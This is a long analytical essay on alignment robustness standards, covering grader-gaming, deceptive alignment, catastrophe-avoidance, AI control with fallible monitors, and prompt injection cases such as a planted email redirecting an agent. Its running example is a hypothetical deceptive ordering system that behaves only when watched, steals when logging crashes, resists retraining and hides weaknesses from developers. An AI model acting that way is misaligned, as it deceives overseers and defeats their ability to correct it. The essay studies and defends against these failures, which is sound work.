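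Which plans are compared matters as much as how many. The opponent in the diamond debate described a program that scores how much an image looks like a face. A search over all possible images would find meaningless patterns with extremely high scores. But if another program generates 10,000 natural-looking pictures and we keep the five that score highest, they will probably all show faces. The defender accepted this for batches up to a certain size. If one generated picture in a million fools the scorer, a batch of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one, while a batch of a hundred million would contain about a hundred.

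### Turner's case for values that steer

Turner thinks that most of this danger comes from one way of designing agents, in which a grader scores plans and the agent's main or only goal is to find plans with high scores. Such an agent has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes, since a bad plan that mistakenly gets a high score serves its goal as well as a good plan does. Someone choosing the most enjoyable of five plans for a day with their brother also scores plans, but Turner doesn't object to this, because the person wants an enjoyable day rather than a high score.

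He and Garrett Baker illustrate the difference with two imaginary children whose mothers want them to study hard and behave well. One comes to care about doing what his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour, while the other comes to care about working hard and behaving well.

At first the two act alike. Then the child who cares about ratings notices that his mother likes the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans a little higher when they involve the teacher. He starts spending less time on his work and more time near the gym. As he gets smarter, he finds stranger flaws in her judgement. Perhaps if he drew certain symbols on a blackboard and tilted his head at the right angle, she would give him ten million points instead of the usual eight or nine. The child who cares about the work has no reason to exploit these flaws. He keeps studying, and because he wants to stay hard-working,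 he also watches for things that might change his values.

Turner's account of values explains why the child's values needn't be perfect. He describes values as influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values sweets might have thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for a sweet when she sees one, planning to buy some when she is hungry, or salivating when she hears the word. If she stopped salivating at the word, she would still value sweets. Similarly, a student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will both probably do well at school. Neither student has a single internal number that measures how well a plan serves their values, so there is nothing for a search to push to an extreme.

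On this view, values direct the search rather than being its target. They influence which plans the agent considers and how long it thinks about each. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking can predict that a line of thought would mislead it, and avoid that thought for the same reasons it avoids other bad choices. In another of Turner's stories, the hard-working child meets friends outside school who are talking about a video game. He expects the conversation to distract him during mathematics, so he makes an excuse and leaves.

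A value can even be terrible in some situations. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes angry and abusive towards his wife. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, he will stay away and try to get rid of whatever causes it. He fails the every-input standard badly, because the house is an input that makes him act against everything he cares about, but his better values keep him from going there ("Weaker standards and what each would let through" turns this idea into a formal requirement).

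Turner advises abandoning designs that motivate an agent by a grader's scores. He is about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that is robust against an equally capable agent, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He thinks improving both together doesn't help. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, but not if the inventor knows how the checker works and designs the plan to fool it. He makes an exception for agents that can choose only among a few simple actions, because they have little room for trickery.

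Turner accepts that the kind of agent he prefers is not immune. When someone suggested that the hard-working child might read about neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration, Turner agreed that this could happen. He argues that mistakes of this size should be rare, because the child would not be looking for plans that fool him.

### Which objections survive

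The most damaging objection is that imperfect values can fail in a way that reflection does not catch. The defender of robustness let the diamond agent choose between simulating other superintelligences that might be hostile, learning to make diamonds, and learning to make Liemonds, which its values wrongly count as diamonds. A reflective agent rejects the simulation because those superintelligences could manipulate it. It then chooses Liemonds because they take fewer resources to make. By its own standards it has not been fooled, so it has no reason to correct itself.

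This objection still holds. Reflection helps an agent stay faithful to its learned objective but does not bring that objective closer to the base objective. The man in the holiday home is protected because he disapproves of what he does there, and he would go back if he approved.

Turner offers a partial answer by comparing two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He thinks both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, so small differences in what an agent cares about need not ruin the result. That seems right for colours. The argument helps in practice only if the flaws that training leaves behind are more like a preference for pink than a failure to notice fakes, and neither side had evidence about this. Turner also says that a superintelligence with the wrong values would be deadly.

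Another objection is that instilling the values still involves selecting strongly on imperfect judgements. Turner suggests creating a diamond-seeking agent by taking a model that has already learned about the world and rewarding it for collecting diamonds. Somebody has to decide when it has collected one. If that person sometimes accepts glass, training will strengthen whatever the agent did to get the glass accepted.

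The defender described how this could go wrong even with careful correction. Suppose the agent stumbles on a scoring mistake about every 100 steps of training, and the developers' corrections remove it about 50 steps later. Until then, the agent receives high scores for exploiting the mistake. The corrections change the value network but may not weaken the habit of trying odd tricks, and the next mistake strengthens that habit again. The opponent replied that the habit of making real diamonds earns rewards far more steadily and should gradually replace the habit of trying tricks.

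This objection still applies in a weaker form. Turner does not object to using a grader during training, and he argues that a system need not adopt the score that shaped it as its goal. A participant in the discussion gave the example of GPT-3, a language model that was trained very hard to predict text but, if asked to choose its own training material, does not choose the most predictable text. Training also scores only what the system has done, whereas a planner can score anything it can imagine. Training therefore puts optimization pressure on fewer of the grader's mistakes, but those mistakes can become part of the agent's values.

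Another criticism is that Turner's two children might both be graders, one simple and one sophisticated. One commenter imagined an agent that uses a procedure called Eval to estimate how good plans are by its ideal values. When the agent applies Eval to the plan "search very widely and do whatever Eval rates highest", a good enough Eval would account for its own errors, predict that the search would find one, and give the plan a low score. It would also give a high score to replacing itself with a more accurate version. This agent avoids its own bad inputs, as Turner wants, even though it makes all its decisions using a grader.

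Turner's own rough program for a diamond-seeking agent somewhat supports this. The program starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes at a time, and accepts a change if it predicts that more diamonds will result. It stops when it finds no further improvement. The program still selects plans by a score, though from a narrow range.

The criticism holds as a point about how to describe agents. Whether an agent searches for its grader's highest score or stops when the search itself looks untrustworthy matters more to how dangerous it is than whether it has a grader. But the criticism doesn't show that a sophisticated grader would be easy to get. Another commenter found the Eval proposal tempting but admitted not knowing their own ideal values. An agent in that position can suspect that Eval is wrong without being able to say where, and it would have trouble telling a better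 Eval from a worse one.

The remaining part of Turner's argument still matters for the every-input standard. An agent won't necessarily aim for a flaw just because it exists, so a system can have many bad inputs and still be safe from its own planning. The defender's argument does apply to agents that maximize a score over a very wide range of plans. For them, the every-input standard is close to what safety requires, at least for errors that make a bad plan look good. An error that makes a good plan look bad only makes the agent miss an opportunity.

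### When self-protection works for people

One participant in the discussion argued that humans prove that a system can be safe without being robust on every input. In this view, people are safe because they do not try to produce extreme errors in their own judgement. This is a better version of the argument from human fallibility because it explains why our flaws usually do so little harm.

It works best against temptations people can foresee. A gambler who asks a casino to ban him for life knows from experience how he behaves there late at night. People can also recognize a danger they have never encountered. The same participant asked readers to imagine a genie offering them a 30,000-word book, optimized to convince them as strongly as possible that the book solves the alignment problem. Most of us would doubt that the solution was real, because we would know the book was written to persuade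 us.

The man with the holiday home can avoid it because he knows what it does to him. He would have no such warning about another house with the same effect, and someone who wanted to exploit him would look for a house like that. A swindler also doesn't explain how he chose his words. In the experiments with hidden-goal assistants described in "Inputs that change human choices and beliefs", few participants noticed anything wrong, so most had no reason to protect themselves.

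The influence can also come from a person's own desires. Turner gives the example of someone with a taste for luxury who wants a golden laptop and reasons that buying it would stimulate the economy and so help other people. The argument serves the desire for luxury by appealing to the desire to help others. Most people would recognize this as motivated reasoning in a friend, but it is harder to notice in oneself. Turner expects the problem to disappear in agents smart enough to settle such conflicts among their values, but nobody has yet examined such agents.

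A person who limits her own search can still be misled by someone else's. Suppose a woman never compares more than ten investments, so she rarely overrates one by much more than 1.5 standard deviations. An advertiser tests a million versions of an offer on a good model of customers like her and sends her only the one the model rates highest. She considers a single offer, but she overrates it as much as if she had picked the best of a million herself, which is by 4.86 standard deviations if the errors follow a bell curve and perhaps far more if they don't. She could correct for this if she knew how many versions the advertiser had tried, but she can't tell that from the offer.

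## Weaker standards and what each would let through

Suppose a group of hospitals is choosing between two AI systems that order medicines, one clumsy and one deceptive. The clumsy system misreads about one invoice in 10,000 and then orders the wrong quantity. The deceptive system never misreads anything, but it wants control of the hospitals' money. It has worked out that its developers would retrain it if they knew this, so it orders medicines perfectly as long as it thinks someone could check. About once in ten million orders, the program that logs its actions crashes, and when the deceptive system notices, it empties the hospitals' account.

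Both systems' behaviour fails the every-input standard, and the clumsy one fails a thousand times as often. But only the deceptive system competently pursues a goal of its own. That danger led Hubinger and colleagues to distinguish robust alignment from pseudo-alignment. They call this form of pseudo-alignment "deceptive alignment", in which the system understands the base objective well enough to pursue it as a means to an end, without adopting it.

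Deceptive alignment is the strongest reason for a strict standard. A clumsy system misreads invoices whether or not anyone is watching, so it makes sense to weigh its errors by how often they occur. A deceptive system misbehaves on certain inputs because nobody checks them, so a standard that excuses failures on rare or untested inputs excuses the failures that system is waiting to commit. People can behave this way too. An embezzler may keep accurate books for ten years and start stealing only when the auditor falls ill.

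A good replacement for the every-input standard would accept the clumsy system, provided its mistakes are cheap, and reject the deceptive one.

### A low failure rate on a named distribution

The most familiar replacement limits how often a system may fail:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\text{the system fails on } x\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here D is an input distribution that someone has to specify, such as last year's orders from twelve hospitals, and ε is the highest acceptable failure rate. This standard comes from outside AI safety, and most of machine learning and many industries use it. A careful pharmacist would pass with a sensible ε, and the clumsy system also passes if ε is one in 1,000.

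Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, examined when good average behaviour is enough in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Developers can then keep retraining the system on whatever inputs actually arrive. When the inputs change, it does badly for a while and then adapts. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

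$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one. Suppose a wrong order costs at most 50 euros and k is 100. Leaving out a constant factor, the loss over a million orders is 5 million euros, or 5 euros per order. Over 100 million orders it is 50 million euros, which is only 50 cents per order. But if one decision can empty an account of 200 million euros, the formula allows a loss far larger than everything the hospitals own.

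Researchers have proved results of this kind only for learning problems much simpler than training a neural network, but Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly. He also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Even then, low stakes do not guarantee safety. He describes a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still ruin that world gradually if people did not understand the steps.

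The deceptive system passes this standard easily, because one failure in ten million orders is well within most bounds. If the testers take D from the logs, they will measure a failure rate of zero, because the logs contain no orders from the times when logging had crashed. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* makes the general point that if developers make acceptable behaviour part of the training score, they get a guarantee only about the average, and only if the inputs in deployment resemble those in training.

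### A high cost of finding a bad input

Christiano proposed a different measure in 2016. Instead of asking what share of inputs are bad, he asked how hard it is to find one. In symbols, the standard is

$$\min_{a}\ \text{cost}(a) \ge B$$

where a ranges over all the ways of finding an input that makes the system fail, and B is more than any attacker can spend.

Cryptography already relies on this standard. A cipher fails on at least one input, since an intruder who enters the correct key can read everything. Nobody considers this a defect, because a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost nothing to the defender's.

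Cryptography took a long time to get there. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, no cipher withstood a serious attack for decades. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, still seems secure in practice. Defenders of AI systems might eventually pull ahead in the same way, but they were far from it in 2023. An adversary could beat an unprotected version of the Go program KataGo after 0.3% of the program's own training time. Beating a hardened version took 6%, which was twenty times as much but still a small fraction.

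Christiano called his proposed remedy security amplification. He wanted each round of improvement to multiply the effort an attack takes rather than add to it. If an attack takes one hour at first, doubling that time in each of forty rounds raises it to about 125 million years, while adding an hour each round raises it to 41 hours.

The method starts with a person, or a system that imitates one. It splits each message into pieces and gives them to separate copies of her, who answer one another's questions about their pieces. A new system then learns to imitate the whole group, and the process repeats. Suppose she behaves terribly whenever she reads a certain phrase. If each copy sees only one word, none of them reads the phrase, and an attacker would have to get the copies to assemble it.

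Misleading arguments are harder to take apart than phrases. Christiano imagined an argument that convinces someone and still seems convincing when she reviews the steps that convinced her, then reviews that review, and so on for any number of rounds. He wasn't sure whether to call it a bad input, because she would endorse having been convinced. The salesman who could prepare Ana for later reflection raises the same difficulty.

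The proposal also removes only the weaknesses that came from the person, not those that training introduced. It needs a starting point that is already fairly hard to fool, though Christiano thought people met this condition. He later added that splitting up the work could not succeed on its own. A sceptic compared the proposal to a bureaucracy, which may behave badly even if everyone in it behaves well.

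Careful people do fairly well by this standard as long as only other people are trying to fool them. But the effort an attack takes depends on the attacker's tools as well as the victim. With an AI system that can write 300 well-informed words in a second, a long attempt at persuasion takes much less effort than it used to, even if the listener is as careful as ever.

A system can also pass while being obviously unacceptable. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of research notes, describes an AI system with an instruction to kill everyone if it ever receives the solution to a certain logic puzzle. If nobody can solve the puzzle, no search will find the dangerous input. According to the notes, we may still object to the instruction. That seems right, because whoever made the puzzle may have kept the solution.

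The deceptive ordering system is more realistic and nearly as hard to catch. Testers might have to imitate a logging crash very accurately before the system treated it as real. In deployment, though, the logging will eventually crash on its own. The difficulty of constructing a bad input protects against people who search for one, but not against one that occurs naturally.

### No catastrophe on any input

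Some failures are so serious that we would not accept even one. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The standard it suggests keeps the words "every input" but applies them only to such events:

$$c\big(x, \pi(x)\big) = 0 \quad \text{for every plausible } x$$

Here π(x) is what the system does on input x, and c is 1 if a judge would call the decision catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The system may make any number of smaller mistakes.

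The judge has to consider the decision as well as the result, and whether we can reasonably expect the system to handle the input it received. A commenter on the proposal explained that if the judge considered only results and anything could happen around the car, a pedestrian would die in some cases whatever the car did, so no car could pass.

This makes the standard fairly lenient toward people. A nurse who gives a fatal dose because someone forged the laboratory report has not made a catastrophically bad decision, given what she saw. Many careful people might pass, but we can't be sure, because nobody has searched for the inputs that would make them fail. FAR.AI's essay mentions cult members who lost their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives through manipulation.

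The essay applies a similar standard to machines, counting robustness as solved if nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This standard would accept attackers who can always trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade. In the essay's toy example, stickers on road signs make a self-driving car circle the block, because its reward model wrongly gives 3 points for circling, compared with 1 for arriving and −10 for crashing. This annoys the passengers but doesn't kill anyone. The essay gives even this modest goal a 20% chance of success before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance of success only afterwards, and a 35% chance of never succeeding, based on its authors' personal estimates in 2023.

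In principle, developers could train a system to meet the standard by searching all possible surroundings for a catastrophe. Whenever they found one, they would add it to the training data with a very low score and search again. Christiano argues that this process must end if the system is a competent learner, but the search would take impossibly long, so he suggests replacing the search with a second AI system that learns to cause catastrophes in simulation.

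The second system could miss some failures. As an illustration, Christiano supposes that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then reveal about two dozen failures, and a thousand times as much computing power would add only about ten. The real world is much more complex than any simulation and could produce many of the failures that the search missed.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried the approach on a harmless substitute for a catastrophe. A language model suggested ways to continue a text, and a classifier had to filter out those in which someone was injured. People used a tool to help them look for injuries the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on what they found. FAR.AI's essay cites this work as evidence that language models remain exploitable even after a lot of such training.

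A system that does its damage slowly can pass. If the deceptive system added one euro to every invoice and kept the money, no single order would be a catastrophe. A system can also seem to pass if its judge does not recognize a catastrophic action. Christiano's answer is to make the judge a team of people and AI systems that is more capable than the system in training.

The deceptive system that empties the account does fail this standard, because the logging crash is a plausible input and the theft is a catastrophe. Such a failure is hard to detect, but Christiano hopes that developers can find it by looking inside the network. He is mainly concerned with what he calls malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. A network becomes intelligent only through training, so any part that never ran in training should be incapable of clever sabotage. A malign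 failure would therefore have to use parts that did run, and the system would have to check, even in training, whether to act. In this example, it would check on every order whether the logging was working.

He compares this to aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans appear to work willingly. If the aliens could read their minds, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape.

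But inspecting a model's thinking is safe only if developers respond correctly to what they find. If they train until the suspicious signs disappear, they may remove only the deception they can recognize. Christiano would treat a single discovery of deception as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Acting only where competent

A careful person doesn't try to answer everything. A family doctor refers a patient with a strange rash to a specialist, and we think better of her for it. We can turn this into a standard with two parts:

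$$\pi(x) = \text{ask} \ \text{ or } \ \pi(x) \text{ is correct, for every } x; \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\pi(x) = \text{ask}\big] \le q$$

Without the limit q on how often the system may stop or ask, a system that always asks would pass. Rules that let a classifier decline to answer are an old idea in statistics.

*Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* studies a learner that faces inputs chosen by an adversary and must decide when to check for possible catastrophe. The number of checks can grow more slowly than the number of decisions. If it grew with the square root, for example, a million decisions would need 1,000 checks and 100 million would need 10,000, so the learner would interrupt people on a smaller share of decisions over time. But the result assumes that the learner already has a roughly adequate idea of how often to check, erring on the side of caution.

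That assumption fails when an input both fools a system and makes it confident. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% while falling into the trap, so it would not have asked for help. Ana likewise asked nobody about the holiday homes, because nothing about them seemed wrong to her. Careful people do well by this standard when something is visibly strange, but much worse when someone has deliberately made it look ordinary.

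Where stopping halfway would do harm, as in surgery, the system has to decide whether it is competent before it starts.

The deceptive system empties the account deliberately, so it has no uncertainty to report. Read literally, the standard excludes it, because the theft is an incorrect action that it took without asking. In practice, though, testers would measure how often a system acts wrongly without asking on some set of test inputs, and the deceptive system would score perfectly on those. It could even ask a few sensible questions to seem more trustworthy.

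Developers can avoid relying on the system's judgement by fixing the range of permitted inputs. If a system may only choose among 40 medicines and 20 quantities, it has 800 possible orders, and a pharmacist can decide in advance which are acceptable for each ward. But this works only for narrow tasks.

### Guarding against one's own known weaknesses

Alex Turner argues that a reflective agent will steer clear of inputs that would corrupt it. We can turn this into a requirement. Let W be the set of situations in which the system expects to act against its present values. It must then

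- adopt only plans that keep the chance of reaching W below some small δ
- tell its developers what it knows about W
- let them repair the weakness, and help if it can.

The man who turns abusive in one holiday home satisfies the first condition if he stays away from it, and the others if he tells his wife and accepts treatment. This standard suits people better than the other five. People with faults can meet it by dealing responsibly with the ones they know about, which is much of what we mean when we call someone trustworthy.

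FAR.AI's essay describes a version of the third condition for machines. Developers could regularly return the main system to an earlier state and retrain it with an overseer that has learned from its own mistakes. The overseer could be fooled once, as long as the same trick did not keep working. If the main system behaved differently after retraining, that would suggest it had been exploiting the earlier overseer.

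The standard does nothing about weaknesses that a system doesn't recognize, such as the diamond agent's failure to notice fakes. A more dangerous flaw is that the deceptive system also protects its present values very carefully. It sees retraining as the input most likely to corrupt it, and it behaves well under observation to avoid being retrained. Guarding its values makes a system safer only if those values are good. The third condition is meant to keep a system from guarding bad values. It requires the system to accept repairs even to things it doesn't consider faults, and alignment researchers call a system that does so corrigible. One commenter on Christiano's catastrophe proposal thought that even a corrigible agent of modest ability would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. But the deceptive system would report a few harmless weaknesses, welcome the repairs, and keep quiet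 about the rest.

### A safe system made of parts that can be fooled

The standards so far apply to a single mind. A bank does not require every clerk to be impossible to fool, only that no fooled clerk can ruin it. For a system with n safeguards, each of which could stop a harmful act, the standard is

$$\Pr\big[\text{all } n \text{ safeguards fail together}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

If three safeguards each miss one harmful act in ten, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same act one time in 1,000. If half of each safeguard's misses come from a flaw that all three share, all three miss about one act in 20. Making the safeguards different from one another can therefore help more than improving any one of them.

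#### When a main system exploits its helpers

FAR.AI's essay calls its version of this idea fault-tolerant alignment. It applies to plans in which helper systems train or check the main one. The table gives the essay's ratings of five such plans.

| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model scores the main system in training | Medium | High | High |
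| AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for people alone | Medium | High | High |
| The main system learns to imitate people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Copies of an imitator work together, and a new system learns to imitate the group | High | Low | Medium |
| A tool tests or inspects the main system without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system has the most incentive to fool the helper when the helper provides its training score, because fooling the helper can then raise that score. Copies of an imitator have the best information about their own weaknesses, so they are very able to exploit one another, but they try to avoid questions that would lead another copy astray. The main system's ability to fool the helper also depends on its computing power and on whether it has only a rough description of the helper, can query it, or can read its parameters.

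A tool that checks the main system only once, at the end, is hard to fool because the system cannot practise against it. But according to the essay, a company whose very expensive system fails the check will adjust the training and try again. Suppose a deceptive system has a 5% chance of passing each time, and each adjustment changes how it hides its goals but not the goals themselves. Over 20 attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 64%.

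The essay recommends several precautions:

- Give each part only the access it needs, so that developers have to secure a small trusted core rather than everything.
- Keep the main system away from its helpers. If training doesn't need a helper, the main system should not be able to query it, and the helper's findings should not feed back into training.
- Use helpers that work in different ways, such as one that tests behaviour and one that inspects the network's insides. As long as one of them is not fooled, it can give a warning.
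- If a helper has to provide the training score, put less pressure on it, for example by taking the best of a limited number of answers from a system that imitates people.

If people act on any single warning, and each of three helpers wrongly objects to one harmless order in 100, people will have to check almost 3% of all harmless orders. The essay also acknowledges that a trick against one helper often works on another, and that a main system could combine several tricks in one input.

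#### How people protect themselves

Human institutions have long relied on the same principle. When a bank requires a second signature, the second clerk is an extra helper, but adds no protection if they sign whatever the first clerk has signed.

A cooling-off period makes a decision reversible for a while. In the European Union, people who buy something online can usually withdraw within 14 days. This would have saved Ana in the version of her story with the midnight deadline. In the original version, it would have helped only if somebody had told her about the company's loan during those two weeks. It is also unclear how much a cooling-off period protects people from skilful persuasion. The effect of the political conversations with AI systems had mostly worn off five to ten months later, but nobody measured how much was left after 14 days.

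The separation of powers gives different people the authority to make laws, carry them out and judge disputes about them, so that someone who fools or corrupts one group does not gain control of everything. Staggered elections also help. Voters elect only about a third of the United States Senate every two years, so enthusiasm in one election cannot replace all its members. Developers could similarly train helpers at different times and on different data, so that one flaw in the data does not affect them all.

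Some safeguards target people who behave well only while someone is watching. Banks, for example, often require certain employees to take two consecutive weeks of leave, during which a colleague does their work and may notice anything the absent employee has been hiding. The bank doesn't have to suspect the employee or guess how they might be stealing.

#### Hidden instructions and scams

This standard matters in practice now that AI agents read email and browse the web. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from the company's testing. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email got it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

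The company trained another AI system to find such attacks and uses the results to train the agent and improve the safeguards around it. It still considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams on people. It says it aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly, which is the attack-cost standard.

In the same month, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reached a similar conclusion in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He therefore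 thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

His advice follows the whole-system standard. Developers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and should use ordinary programs that text cannot manipulate to limit what the system can do. He likes a rule from an online discussion that a model reading material from a stranger should have only the stranger's permissions. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool.

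Comparing prompt injection to scams has become more common. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls it a type of social engineering, or manipulating someone into giving up information or access. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering rather than simple commands to ignore earlier instructions.

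The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing agents that fall for prompt injection with people who fall for scams. People can learn to recognize scams, it argues, whereas only the company can fix the agent. The comparison also suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do and still use the internet. This applies the argument from human fallibility to a product, and the objection to it is a good one. A secretary who opens a letter telling her to ignore her employer knows that the letter comes from somebody else, while a language model has no built-in way to distinguish its employer's instructions from other people's. The model also works for millions of people at once, with the same weaknesses for all of them.

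But the comparison does support limits on what agents can do. Shops cap the refunds their staff can give and look into unusual patterns, because staff may fall for a false story about a broken kettle. If agents are at least as easy to fool as staff, they need limits at least as tight. OpenAI's agent, for example, asks the user to confirm purchases and emails. This safeguard is strongest when a separate program enforces it, since a hidden instruction that redirects the model might also stop it from asking.

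#### The deceptive system under guard

Such limits work whatever the reason for the bad behaviour. If the hospitals' bank pays only approved suppliers, and only up to a fixed amount each day, the deceptive system gains little from a logging crash. The limits stop it from achieving its goal, but the standard doesn't reveal that it is still deceptive.

How long this lasts depends on how capable the system is and how much it controls. A deceptive system looks for gaps in the safeguards, which a clumsy one would run into only by chance, and it can wait for several safeguards to fail together. It may also persuade the people who maintain the safeguards, or cooperate with copies of itself that work as helpers. Each time the hospitals extend its permissions because of its excellent record, they give it more to gain from turning on them. A whole-system standard is therefore most reliable for systems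 with modest abilities and permissions, and least reliable for the very powerful systems that made researchers worry about deceptive alignment.

### The six standards compared

Of the six standards, only the ban on catastrophes excludes the deceptive system by definition without requiring correct answers to ordinary questions, but it is the hardest to check. The whole-system standard doesn't exclude the deceptive system but can limit the damage it does. The two work well together because a payment limit is simple enough to check on every input and turns some possible catastrophes into ordinary losses.

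| Standard | Attainable? | Checkable? | Fair between people and machines? | Excludes the deceptive system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low failure rate on a named distribution | Yes, for many tasks | Yes, unless the rate has to be extremely low | Yes, if it allows for the number of decisions and for shared failures | No |
| High cost of finding a bad input | Yes for ciphers, not yet for neural networks | Partly, since a failed search proves little | In principle, but nobody can search people as thoroughly | No, if the sign it waits for is hard to fake |
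| No catastrophe on any input | Yes for narrow systems, unknown for general ones | Yes for simple limits, otherwise very difficult | Mostly, since it judges decisions by the evidence available | Yes, if what it plans is a catastrophe |
| Acting only where competent | Partly, since some inputs fool a system and make it confident | Only on the inputs that testers try | Yes, though both do badly when a trap looks ordinary | Literally yes, but not in any practical test |
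| Guarding against known weaknesses | Yes, for weaknesses the system recognizes | Only for weaknesses that it reports or others find | Yes, and people meet it best | No, since it can hide what matters |
| Whole system safe although parts can be fooled | Yes, where outside limits can cap the harm | Yes for fixed limits, less so for the independence of safeguards | Yes, since people work under similar safeguards | No, but it can contain the system while the safeguards hold |

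## Testing a system against a chosen standard

Suppose the hospitals decide that their ordering system may make a serious mistake in at most one order in 100,000. To find out whether a particular system meets this standard, they need a test with five steps:

1. Name the inputs the system will receive and the acts that count as failure.
2. Run the system on a random sample of ordinary inputs.
3. Search deliberately for inputs that make it fail, with a stated budget.
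4. Estimate how often it would fail at the scale of real use.
5. Report what remains unknown.

Testers should define failure before they see any results, because afterwards they will be tempted to excuse some failures. A short program can detect some kinds of failure, such as a payment that exceeds a limit. But nobody has written a formula that equals 1 whenever a language model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, as the security researcher Nicholas Carlini points out in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Testers therefore rely on definitions that need some judgement, such as deciding what was in scope for a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says a model cheats if it does something out of scope or explicitly prohibited to achieve its task, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

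### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the hospitals test 10,000 randomly chosen orders and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p) to the power 10,000. The rate at which this chance falls to 5% is

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

If the true failure rate were higher than 3 in 10,000, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Statisticians call this rate a 95% upper bound, and for n clean tests it is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The testers would need about 300,000 clean tests to lower the bound to the hospitals' one in 100,000, and about three billion to lower it to one in a billion.

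The tests also have to be independent. If the testers make their 10,000 orders by changing the patient's name in 100 real ones, they may learn little more than they would from 100 tests, and the bound is then closer to 3 in 100.

Even with independent tests, the bound applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Suppose the testers use last year's orders, and 1% of next year's orders are for a drug introduced since. The system could get all of those wrong, 10 million in every billion orders, and the bound for last year's orders would still be correct. Even a billion tests drawn from the logs would not expose the deceptive system in "Weaker standards and what each would let through", because it steals only when the logging has crashed.

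Attackers change the mix of inputs too, because someone who finds a message that makes the system fail can send it again and again.

### Searching with a stated budget

A report that no attack worked means little unless it includes the number and kind of attacks the testers tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, gives some results by the number of attempts an attacker gets. With n attempts, the model passes only if it resists all n.

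The card also includes results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, using 1,810 prompt injections. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of this kind, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. At that rate, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

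Carlini's account of image classifiers shows how easily a weak search can make a system look safe. Researchers knew how to attack a classifier, yet they kept publishing defences that others soon broke. In one demonstration, Carlini tested a defence from a leading computer security conference. The defended classifier got 92% of ordinary pictures right, but when he ran the defenders' own attack on a subset of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, which showed that the attack wasn't working. He changed one character in the code so that the search went in the opposite direction, and accuracy dropped to 5%.

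The best defences did better than this, but they stopped improving. In 2020, accuracy under attack on the CIFAR10 pictures seemed on course to reach about 90% within a few years. Four years later it had improved little, despite more than 9,000 papers on the subject over a decade. Carlini suggests that the problem may have been too hard, because the attacker had full access to the model and could make any change to any pixel within a size limit.

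He could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. Language models may be easier to defend, because an attacker can change text in fewer ways than an image, but he argued that nobody would know whether a defence had succeeded.

When a search for weaknesses finds nothing, either the system has none of the kind sought or the search missed them. Testers can learn which is more likely by planting a known weakness in a copy of the system and running the same search on the copy. If the search misses the planted weakness, then finding nothing in the original system is very little evidence that the original has no weakness.

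Developers can also mislead themselves by testing a system on attacks it has already trained against. The hardened versions of the Go program KataGo stopped the original adversary and then lost to new ones. To reduce this problem in its fixed tests of harmful requests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data. This is a much better test of whether a defence generalizes, though a real attacker may still try something that neither attacking model would.

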